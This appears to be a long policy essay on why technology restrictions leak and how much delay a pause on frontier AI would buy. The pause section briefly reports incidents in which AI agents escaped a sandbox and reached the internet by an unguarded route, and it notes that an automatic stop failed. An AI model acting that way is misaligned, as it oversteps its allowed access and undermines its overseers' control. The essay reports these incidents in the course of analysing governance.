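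Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether VPNs had distorted their result. They looked at the first week alone, assuming few people would have a VPN by then, and found a fall of 8.7 percent, which they thought was reassuringly similar to the figure for the whole month. But VPN searches had peaked on the first working day, so the first week was not free of VPN use. A larger fall in the first week than over the whole month would also be expected if people were regaining access. If developers had no access at all in the first week, the monthly average would mean that they recovered about a quarter of the loss. That is only a rough guess, since the two figures are within each other's margin of error.

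Nobody counted how many Italians used ChatGPT before or during the block, so its leakage rate is unknown. Some people may also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that still worked in Italy. Output fell by 5.2 percent on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent on the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat these figures as similar, though one would expect a smaller fall in the supported languages if some people had switched.

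Longer blocks may leak even more. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) trained a program to recognise wording that early versions of ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve", and ran it on the abstracts of scientific papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023 the program flagged about one abstract in eight, and use was 7.7 percent higher in countries without legal access. Most of the papers from those countries were Chinese, and the gap appeared before China's first major chatbot opened to the public.

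Scientists who write in a second language have more use for a tool that polishes English, so they might have used ChatGPT even more without the block. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. This is good evidence that the block did not stop scientists from using ChatGPT, but weaker evidence about people who need the tool less or have fewer contacts abroad.

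Both blocks worked by location, which a VPN can disguise. A VPN could not get around Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026, because the models were switched off for everyone. But a block that some people evade can still achieve its purpose. The Italian authority wanted OpenAI to change how it handled personal data, and OpenAI made changes within a month.

### Data centres on the ballot

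On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose the restrictive side in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Voters were worried about electricity costs and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), and about pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

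Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Granville and Piqua, banned all data centres, and four, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. A data centre just under that limit could run nearly 18,000 H100 chips, since each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory.

These votes are too recent to estimate a leakage rate. A data centre takes years to plan and build, and working out where a blocked project went would require knowing which other sites its developer had considered. Some of the bans may also have been passed where no project was planned.

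Developers have plenty of other places to go, since the United States has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and only a few dozen voted. A company that has not yet broken ground loses some planning work and perhaps its place in the queue for a grid connection, but no buildings. Most blocked projects will therefore probably go ahead elsewhere after a delay, unless restrictions spread much further. They might, given that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres in an October poll that Trapnell cites.

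Singapore's experience supports this guess. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began allowing a limited number again in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, the neighbouring Malaysian state, which went within a few years from almost no large data centres to one of the biggest markets in Southeast Asia. Johor also had cheap land and power, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

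A ban that pushes a project into the next county can still succeed if the complaint was about noise or water use, because those move with the project. It may fail if the complaint was about electricity demand, because both counties often buy from the same regional market. Ohio, for example, shares a market with northern Illinois and with Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

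### Mobility and permission

Italians could adapt within days because they had no equipment to move and needed no one's permission. Bitcoin miners had to ship heavy machines and find someone abroad with cheap power, and mining took about six months to recover. Data centres will probably take even longer to relocate, since a developer needs land, a grid connection and the consent of local officials.

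Leakage is slower when it needs a host's permission, and the host can later withdraw it. Kazakhstan took in many of China's miners, and its hash rate reached 27 EH/s in October 2021. By January it had slipped to 25 EH/s, after power cuts, an internet shutdown, higher taxes on mining and a crackdown on unregistered miners. But miners had other options, and the American hash rate rose by 28 EH/s over the five months to January, more than Kazakhstan's total at its peak.

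## Why did some restrictions hold while others leaked?

Mobility explains much of how bitcoin miners responded to bans, but not why nobody has released a gene drive or why clinics that sell three-person IVF have not sold edited embryos. The table compares six restrictions. Its entries on demand are judgements, and several others are rough.

| | Police face recognition (San Francisco, Austin) | Gene drives | Gene-edited babies | AI chips to China | Encryption exports, 1990s | Bitcoin mining in China |
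|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule bound | City departments | Governments in the biodiversity treaty, not strictly | Scientists and clinics in about 75 countries | Sellers, not Chinese buyers | American exporters | Miners in China |
| Capable actors | Many outside agencies | A few teams | Embryo-editing laboratories working with a fertility clinic | Very few makers, many resellers | Many, in at least 35 countries | Many |
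| Chokepoint | None | Long-term funding, loosely | None | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML | None | None |
| Cost of entry | An email | Years in a secure insectary | Modest for an equipped laboratory | About $25,000 a chip | Almost nothing | Machines and cheap power |
| Visibility of breaches | Low | High, if the drive works | Low | Perhaps a quarter come to light | High | High in total, low by place |
| Demand | Moderate | Strong, but not among those who can build one | Small so far | Very strong | Strong among a minority | Strong |
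| Substitutes | Other agencies' searches | Oxitec's mosquitoes, *Wolbachia* | Embryo testing | Slower chips, rented chips, Huawei | Foreign products | Mining abroad |
| Penalty so far | None known | None, no known breach | Three years in prison for He Jiankui | One guilty plea, others charged | None for PGP's author | Shutdowns in 2021 |
| Outcome so far | Probably fewer searches | No release, mostly for other reasons | One known breach, three children | Large cut, partly refilled | Five-year delay for ordinary users, almost none for the determined | World total down for half a year, then recovery |

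With six cases and nine rows, almost any theory will fit some of the evidence, so it is more useful to look for the case that contradicts each theory.

### Five explanations

Restrictions are easier to enforce when few people can break them, because governments have fewer people to persuade or watch. Only a handful of teams can build a gene drive that works in malaria mosquitoes, and a handful of organisations fund them. Some Cold War treaties also had few parties. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and it lasted until 2002, when the United States left over missiles in North Korea and Iran, which were outside the treaty. The number of people who can break a rule matters more than the number who can make the product. One company designs most AI chips, yet hundreds of thousands reached China illegally, because buyers in many countries can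 obtain them lawfully and pass them on. Embryo editing doesn't fit this pattern well, since any fertility clinic can transfer an edited embryo but only one scientist is known to have arranged it.

Visible breaches should be easier to stop, but somebody must be able and willing to act on them. OpenAI obeyed Italy's order against ChatGPT, and anyone there with a web browser could check. In Austin, several detectives hid requests in emails. PGP was on the internet for anyone to download, and the American government could not get it back. New Zealand's government knew that farmers were spreading the rabbit virus and soon legalized the practice. San Francisco's police listed their own five breaches in a public report, and the city imposed no penalty.

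Weak demand probably explains most of the restraint on gene-edited babies, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing their embryos. Three-person IVF, which the same American rule blocks, had paying customers and moved to clinics abroad. But it was also much closer to working than embryo editing, so the comparison doesn't show whether weak demand or an unready technique held back gene editing.

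Demand for embryo editing may not stay weak. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* reports that more patients are receiving gene-editing treatments for inherited diseases and can still pass the mutation to their children.

Some technologies stay unused even though people want them. Gene drives are one example, although the people who most need one against malaria cannot make it. Expanding bullets are a clearer example. They widen inside the body and stop a person more reliably than ordinary bullets, so police forces and hunters use them. Armies have still mostly kept to an 1899 ban on using them in war.

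Shared professional norms worked in 1974, when the biologists who asked for a pause on recombinant DNA were the people who would otherwise have done the experiments. Police officers' professional norms, by contrast, favour running the search. Mike Sena, who runs the San Francisco area's fusion center, told MacMillan that if his analysts had a lead on a murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it".

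The norm against embryo editing held only partly. Scientists widely condemned He Jiankui, but several of his American contacts had known or suspected what he was doing and alerted nobody. The earlier taboo on editing embryos in a dish had lasted only a few years. Norms seem to work better on people who need their colleagues' good opinion to get grants and publish papers than on people like John Zhang and Valery Zukin, who sold three-person IVF and mainly needed patients.

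Restrictions on chips have held better than restrictions on encryption in large part because a government can withhold chips. Encryption software needed nothing that a government could withhold, and it reached nearly everyone who wanted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this feature of chips, arguing that monitoring them is feasible largely because their production is so complex and centralised.

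Embryo editing is again the exception, because it uses ordinary laboratory supplies but has had only one known breach in eight years. An input can also become harder to control. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly and that companies keep publishing research on efficient distributed training, which spreads the work over many separate machines.

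Demand and inputs together seem to explain more than the other three factors. Strong demand overcame the rules on encryption and bitcoin mining, where people could copy the software or ship the machines, although this took the miners about six months. It only partly overcame the chip controls. There was little demand for embryo editing, and the rules against it mostly held with almost nothing to enforce them. This pattern comes from six cases, and there is probably another that doesn't fit it.

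### The research on restraint

Matthijs Maas, Jeffrey Heninger and Charlie Harrison have each looked for restraint across a wider range of technologies.

Maas, in an essay for Verfassungsblog, surveys the public record for technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built. He sorts the delays by cause. Sometimes nobody saw the opportunity, as with the flying shuttle, which appeared in 1733 after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. Sometimes a government intervened, as when Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Other delays came from doubts about the law, local taste, infighting among officials, or earlier choices that drew money elsewhere. The abandoned projects he lists include a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a bomb with the force of ten billion tons of TNT, proposed by the physicist Edward Teller.

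Maas concludes that states have held back more often than their interests alone would predict, and more often than people expected at the time. But he finds that their motives were mixed, and he credits real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. He also thinks restraint came more easily when a project would take a long time and yield no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weaker or missing in AI.

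Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied fewer cases in more depth. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, and then AI Impacts picks promising ones to investigate. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises his three case studies:

- Geoengineering, here the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
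- Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts is most confident that social norms can restrain even a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them. A company that infected volunteers without permission would risk a fine and could also lose its standing in medicine. Scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something good.

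Harrison asked whether protest has ever stopped a technology. The study covers geoengineering experiments, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops. Harrison chose cases where developers had commercial or strategic motives comparable to those behind AI, opponents had similar fears, and protest might have made a difference. The study counts open letters and campaigns as protest, as well as marches.

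Harrison then estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard's cancelled geoengineering test in Sweden | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's de facto moratorium on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Sweden's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |

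The Swedish geoengineering test is the most persuasive case because it was put on hold so soon after the protest. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, published a letter against the test, and Harvard's advisory committee put it on hold about a month later. The test would not have released any particles. Stopping a university's trial run is much easier than stopping a company with billions invested, as Harrison acknowledges. The percentages are judgements made after a few hours of reading on each case, so they are better for ranking the cases than for calculations.

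### Known cases and forgotten ones

Researchers study the cases they have heard of. Heninger looked for temptations that people had resisted, and Harrison looked for protests that might have worked. Their collections can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because they leave out the failures. Reporting on bans has the opposite bias, since journalists write about breaches.

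Maas replies that people also forget the weapons that states dropped. This is a fair point against pessimists, but it doesn't establish how many cases have been forgotten. Since the size of both biases is unknown, we can't assume they cancel out.

Researchers can also draw opposite lessons from a single case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how they use the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They cite its failure as a warning about plans that lock in one country's advantage, but they also cite the serious consideration it received from powerful people as evidence that a new technology can briefly make radical agreements possible.

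A better approach is to pick cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. The Hague peace conference of 1899 provides such a sample, because its delegates banned three new weapons at once: shells filled with poison gas, explosives dropped from balloons, and expanding bullets. Only the ban on bullets lasted. That gives a success rate of one in three, but three bans from more than a century ago are weak evidence.

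*Under what circumstances have governments cancelled AI-type systems?* summarises a larger and more recent study, which found 61 cases where governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused automated decision systems. These are software that helps with tasks such as detecting fraud. The study is far more systematic than a list drawn from memory, and it records the part that lawsuits, oversight bodies and campaigners played. But it leaves out the systems that governments kept, so it too gives no success rate.

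### Unready, unprofitable or only delayed

Some technologies that people supposedly resisted may never have been tempting. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would have profited the biggest reason to doubt its own cases. The health benefits of nuclear power are spread across the whole population, and Pfizer could not have charged for most of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. So the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

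But part of the gain was private. AI Impacts notes that replacing coal with nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, and that drug companies spend billions a year on trials. Even a $10 billion incentive is much larger than the market for edited embryos.

A technology may also be unready because people restrained it. American nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. This argument is strong for nuclear power, which was already generating electricity when the opposition grew. It is weak for gene drives, because the leading teams kept working indoors throughout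 the debate and still do not have a drive ready for release.

Observers can also easily mistake a delay or a reduction for abandonment. Maas counts the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War among the technologies that treaties ended. These programmes mainly used cloud seeding, which means scattering particles in clouds to make them rain. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes research by Zahar Koretsky, who found that the US government quietly withdrew large-scale funding after a public outcry and was spending barely a million dollars a year by 2000. Although the military programme ended, people went on seeding clouds on a small scale to prevent droughts.

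Other restraints held for a time and then gave way. The naval powers limited the size of their fleets for 14 years between the world wars, until Japan let the treaties lapse. Japan's restrictions on firearms also ended. Harrison argues that even if every useful technology eventually spreads, that may take one year or three hundred, and a short pause can still be worth having. This seems right, and it implies that researchers should record how long each restraint lasted instead of sorting cases into successes and failures. AI Impacts dates the resistance to both geoengineering and challenge trials from 1974. Fifty years is a long time, but because these restraints continue, it is only a minimum for how long they will last, and it is weak evidence about whether they will last another fifty.

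### Broken rules that still work

A rule fails legally when people break it and nobody stops or punishes them, and it fails in practice when the activity continues at about the level it would have reached without the rule. The record does not support treating legal failure as proof of practical failure, though commentators often do so.

San Francisco's facial recognition ban failed legally, but not because it was loosely drafted. The ordinance made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny*, 2019). Officers still asked for searches, but the five known requests may be a small fraction of the searches they would have run without the ban.

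The chip controls show the same split on a larger scale. Smuggling was extensive but probably restored only a fifth to a third of the computing power that the controls took away. Similarly, illegal bitcoin mining was widespread in China in January 2022 despite the ban, but mining was still well below its level before the crackdown.

A restriction can likewise fail in practice with almost no violations. PGP's supporters broke no law when they printed its source code and shipped the books to Europe. App stores in Italy removed DeepSeek's app, but anyone there could still download the model's weights. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad without anyone breaking the American rules.

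Even a ban that police obey may not undo earlier uses of the technology. Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers*, reports that Milwaukee's police no longer use face recognition. But cases involving their past use of it remain in the criminal justice system, and the fall in new searches doesn't help the defendants in those cases.

Breaking a ban matters most when a single breach is enough to defeat it, as happened with New Zealand's rabbit virus. He Jiankui's breach mattered less than that one but more than a forbidden face search. It permanently changed the DNA of three children, who may pass the changes on, but no other clinics are known to have copied him.

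## How would leakage work in a pause on frontier AI?

OpenAI has already tried pausing on its own. In the summer of 2026, it paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On September 26 it halted training of its newest models, the second such stop in three months, according to Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026) in *OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to work out who wrote an article, and the agent found an unguarded route to the internet and asked an outside chatbot.

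Neither pause visibly slowed the frontier. A chart Anthropic published in December includes unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model did markedly better than the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic may have started some of that training before OpenAI stopped, and OpenAI had a new internal model by November. Still, this is what one would expect when one company stops and its closest rivals do not.

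At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that competitors may find it hard to agree. The proposals now under discussion would bind more people, in very different ways.

### The proposals as of December 2026

The strictest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any AI system that matches or exceeds human thinking across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also place a moratorium on all other advanced AI development until a new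 federal agency had written rules and set up a review process. A person who broke the rules could face 20 years in prison, and a company a "corporate death penalty".

The definition is broad enough that some of today's models might already meet it, which would turn much of the temporary pause into a permanent ban. The bill would also forbid "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It binds people and companies under American law, but for everyone else it relies on export controls and on agreements that the United States would have to negotiate. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

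The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would regulate frontier companies without stopping them outright. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that government evaluators would work inside the companies and that the commerce secretary could block a dangerous release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could also make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs they use. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. That delay encourages the shift in time that criminologists describe, since a company that expects a limit in 18 months has a reason to train its largest models before then. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan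 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors call the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

Company leaders have proposed norms. On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for resident outside monitors and for capability limits at which every American frontier company would have to stop for checks, to be extended worldwide later. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the idea, 罗 reports. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The proposal is not yet binding. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called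 it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a measurable limit based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage before any reinforcement learning, when a large model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text at the end of that stage, so a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would each promise not to go below a common level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

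Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's proposal to limit models by their loss but found three drawbacks (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them. First, loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149 on a combined measure of ability, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Because companies can substitute reinforcement learning for pretraining, a pause on pretraining would leak inside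 the companies that had agreed to it. Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has made the most far-reaching proposal. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, move AI chips into monitored facilities, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. The cap is very low. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer,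 and that people tend to overestimate the figure (机器之心).

### What could move

Users can move fastest. They would lose nothing under a pause on training alone, because existing models would keep running. If the rule also blocked new releases, they could switch to foreign services within days, as Italians tried to do when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT. Switching would not advance the frontier by itself, but the subscriptions would give foreign developers more money for training.

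Some model weights have already spread, and no rule can undo that. Anyone with enough hardware can train them further. For example, Moonshot turned K3 into the much stronger K3.1 Pro mainly through more reinforcement learning, which a limit that covered only pretraining would have allowed.

Researchers can take their knowledge of methods abroad. US law can punish those who stay, but it mostly can't reach a Chinese or French researcher who goes home. John Zhang took three-person IVF abroad in much the same way. AI researchers may be less eager to leave, though. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development. Some also endorsed the Sanders bill. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA held with similar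 support from researchers, but these signatories are only some of the people who could do the work.

A company could also move a whole training project abroad. Training can be done wherever there are chips and electricity, and many American companies already use data centres in other countries. RSA Data Security used an Australian subsidiary in a similar way in the 1990s. A law that binds a company wherever it works would stop American companies from doing this, but not a new foreign company that hires their staff.

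Compute can leak without any chip crossing a border. If American developers stopped training, they would order fewer chips and try to rent out idle ones, which would lower the price of computing for everyone else. Carbon leakage can work the same way, when cuts in one country's fuel use lower the price of fuel elsewhere. American companies would probably use many of the idle chips to serve customers, and export controls would keep most of the rest from Chinese developers. Developers in Europe or the Gulf would face fewer obstacles to renting them.

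### How much delay would a pause buy?

A simple model can illustrate which of these routes matter. Suppose the leading developers are g months ahead of their nearest followers and pause for T months. The followers progress as fast as the leaders before the pause and at s times that pace during it, so s = 1 means the pause does not affect them and s = 0.5 means they move half as fast.

The followers reach the leaders' frozen level after g/s months. Until then the world frontier stands still, so it stands still for the shorter of T and g/s. If the pause ends first, the whole of T is delay. If the followers catch up first, they have passed the frozen level by sT − g months of progress when the pause ends. Without the pause, the frontier would have advanced by T months, so

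delay = T − (sT − g) = (1 − s)T + g

Suppose a pause lasts 24 months and the paused developers start with a 6-month lead. If the followers progress at the frontier's pre-pause pace (s = 1), they catch up after 6 months and then advance the frontier themselves, so the delay is 6 months. At half that pace (s = 0.5), they need 12 months to catch up and make only 6 months of progress in the remaining 12, so the delay is 18 months.

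The same quantities give a leakage rate, L. The leaders give up T months of progress and the followers replace sT − g of them, so L = s − g/T. In the example, L is 0.75 at s = 1 and 0.25 at s = 0.5. As the pause gets longer, the initial lead matters less and L approaches s.

The table uses leads of 4 months, close to the recent estimates for open models, and 9 months, in line with the older comparison on private tests.

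| Length of pause | Lead of 4, s = 1 | Lead of 4, s = 0.5 | Lead of 9, s = 1 | Lead of 9, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 4 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| 24 months | 4 | 16 | 9 | 21 |

If followers keep their full pace, a pause longer than the leaders' lead adds no further delay, and the leaders fall behind. With a lead (g) of 4 months, a 24-month pause would leave the followers 20 months ahead at full pace (s = 1) and 8 months ahead at half pace (s = 0.5). A government that wanted delay without falling behind would have to end the pause after g/s months, which is 4 months at full pace and 8 at half pace.

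For a single company, the lead that matters is the one over its closest American rival, and that lead is probably shorter than four months. This fits what happened when OpenAI stopped. So the first few months of delay do little harm only if all the leading companies stop together.

The model leaves out some things that would shorten the delay. Paused companies can use the pause to find better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* when summarising Anthropic's objections, and chip factories keep producing. If nobody catches up during a 12-month pause but the leaders soon make back a quarter of the progress they gave up, the lasting delay is 9 months.

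### What raises and lowers s

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. They are right, but the slowdown would mostly come after the followers had caught up. The leaders' existing models would stay on sale during the pause, and a follower could go on distilling them until it had matched them. After that there would be nothing better to copy. So s might be close to 1 until the followers catch up and lower afterwards. If the lead is 4 months and s falls from 1 to 0.5 when they catch up, a 24-month pause gives a delay of 14 months, compared with 16 if s were 0.5 throughout.

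Limited access to chips also slows followers. Moonshot reportedly expects its release interval to double if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. If that happened and each model were as big a step as before, s would be 0.5 for one of the strongest followers. The November rule on remote access is milder than a complete loss, so its effect on s is probably smaller.

However, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind on public tests in early December, despite the chip controls. A large cut in chips has therefore produced a short lag, so s probably falls by less than computing power does. Distillation may partly explain why the lag is short, and a pause would weaken its effect.

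Researchers, customers and cheap computing from the paused country would all raise s. A government that saw the leader stop might also decide to spend more, which would raise s further. If s rose above 1, a long pause could bring the frontier forward. At s = 1.25 and a lead of 4 months, a 24-month pause would bring it forward by 2 months (a delay of minus 2).

If a pause covered the whole United States and the present chip rules were still enforced, developers elsewhere would plausibly advance at 0.6 to 0.9 times the speed at which the frontier would have moved without a pause (s). With a US lead of 4 months, a one-year pause would then delay the frontier by about 5 to 9 months, and a two-year pause by about 6 to 14 months.

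### The case for pausing

People who favour a pause have three good arguments: few companies can reach the frontier, chips are a chokepoint, and even a temporary delay is worthwhile.

There are few frontier developers, perhaps a dozen in the United States and China together. But the number of organisations that could cross a given threshold matters more, and McCandlish's remark suggests that it is larger than people assumed. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 H100s for a year. At $25,000 each, those chips cost $200 million, which many companies and most governments could raise. They would still lack the methods, the data and the lessons of failed experiments behind a successful run, and this is a barrier as long as the people who have that knowledge don't move elsewhere. Frontier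 AI resembles gene drives in that few teams can build it, but it offers far more money to anyone who succeeds.

Compute has been a better chokepoint than anything available for embryo editing or encryption, and the chip controls held fairly well despite smuggling. But they slow a whole research programme, with its thousands of experiments and its customers to serve, much more than they slow a single training run. The median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which together could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under five days. Nobody could gather them all in practice, because they have many owners, but a small fraction of them would be enough to break a limit on single runs.

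The value of a pause depends on what people do with the time. The 1974 pause led to a planned meeting that wrote precautions, but the moratorium on edited embryos has no equivalent. Pachocki's proposal and the Sanders bill are both better designed than the embryo moratorium because each ties the end of the pause to something people must produce. There is also plenty of specific work to do during a pause. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff took two and a half hours to shut it down (罗). Engineers can fix that sort of fault in a few months.

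Support within the industry counts in favour too, although Luo points out that the companies asking everyone to slow down are the ones moving fastest. That gives some reason for suspicion, but it depends on the type of limit. A ceiling on capability lets followers catch up, so the leaders lose their advantage. A limit on the rate of growth, which the SAFE AI Act would permit, keeps everyone in the same order. Leaders would probably prefer a limit on growth, and a follower would probably refuse it.

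### The case against one country going alone

President Trump made the simplest objection at the United Nations in September, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call). Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

The arithmetic partly supports them. At any plausible s, a two-year American pause would leave Chinese developers in front. How bad that is depends on how much military and economic power a lead of several months gives, which we can't learn from the history of local bans. A shorter pause avoids the problem. If s is 0.75, a country with a 4-month lead could pause for a little over 5 months, and the two countries would be level at the end. But a leader that has used up its lead has less to offer a follower in exchange for signing a treaty. Lifland and colleagues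 think instead that domestic regulation could come first and grow into an agreement. The failure of the Baruch Plan, which would have locked in an American advantage, suggests that a follower also won't sign while it is far behind, so the best time to negotiate may be when the gap is small.

A pause could also shift work to less careful developers, as happened with three-person IVF and with face searches in New Orleans. By the earlier rule of thumb, if progress does w times as much harm abroad as at home, the restriction does more harm than good once wL exceeds 1. For a 24-month pause with a lead of 4 months, L is 0.83 at s = 1, so the pause would do net harm if rivals were more than 1.2 times as dangerous. At s = 0.5, L is 0.33 and they would have to be more than three times as dangerous. The calculation treats harm as proportional to progress, which is wrong for a catastrophe that one developer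 could cause alone. The risk of such a catastrophe depends only on who first reaches the capability to cause it, and how carefully.

Chinese developers are not obviously less careful than American ones. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro, though it then published the weights, which no leading American developer has done with a comparable model. OpenAI had found about 24 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-September, but without similar counts from Chinese companies, nobody can compare the two. A company that discloses its incidents may also simply be looking harder.

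The best-supported objection in the record is that work would continue in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff for about twenty years. Training is easier to hide than a programme of that size. The 8,000 H100s in the example above would draw about 11 megawatts, and the Ohio towns that banned only large data centres would allow data centres that draw more than twice that.

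Even so, hidden work would not necessarily ruin a pause. A secret project inside a leading company or country starts with no lead to make up, so g is 0 and the delay is (1 − s)T. If secrecy slows the project to a fifth of the normal pace, a 24-month pause still delays the frontier by about 19 months. The secret project comes out about 5 months ahead, roughly the size of today's lead. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government would accept that risk in exchange for 19 months, and their answers depend on how dangerous they think the technology is.

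### What each kind of rule would have to verify

| Who pauses for a year | Who could carry on | Rough delay | What officials must be able to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city or state | The same companies, in another state | Almost none | Company records, and models on sale locally |
| The United States | Developers in China and elsewhere | 5 to 9 months | Training and research inside a few companies, and chip exports |
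| The United States and China | Secret projects, and countries outside the agreement | Up to 12 months | Chips, what they are doing, and research, in a rival's territory |

A city or a state can do little to stop training. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but their chips are elsewhere, so a ban on training in California would mostly change where staff log in from. The same company would continue the work, so it would not need to catch up. A state has more power over sales to its residents. It can require companies that sell there to disclose incidents or submit to an audit, and they may comply rather than lose millions of customers. Such rules apply to release, though, and a company could keep training models for its own use.

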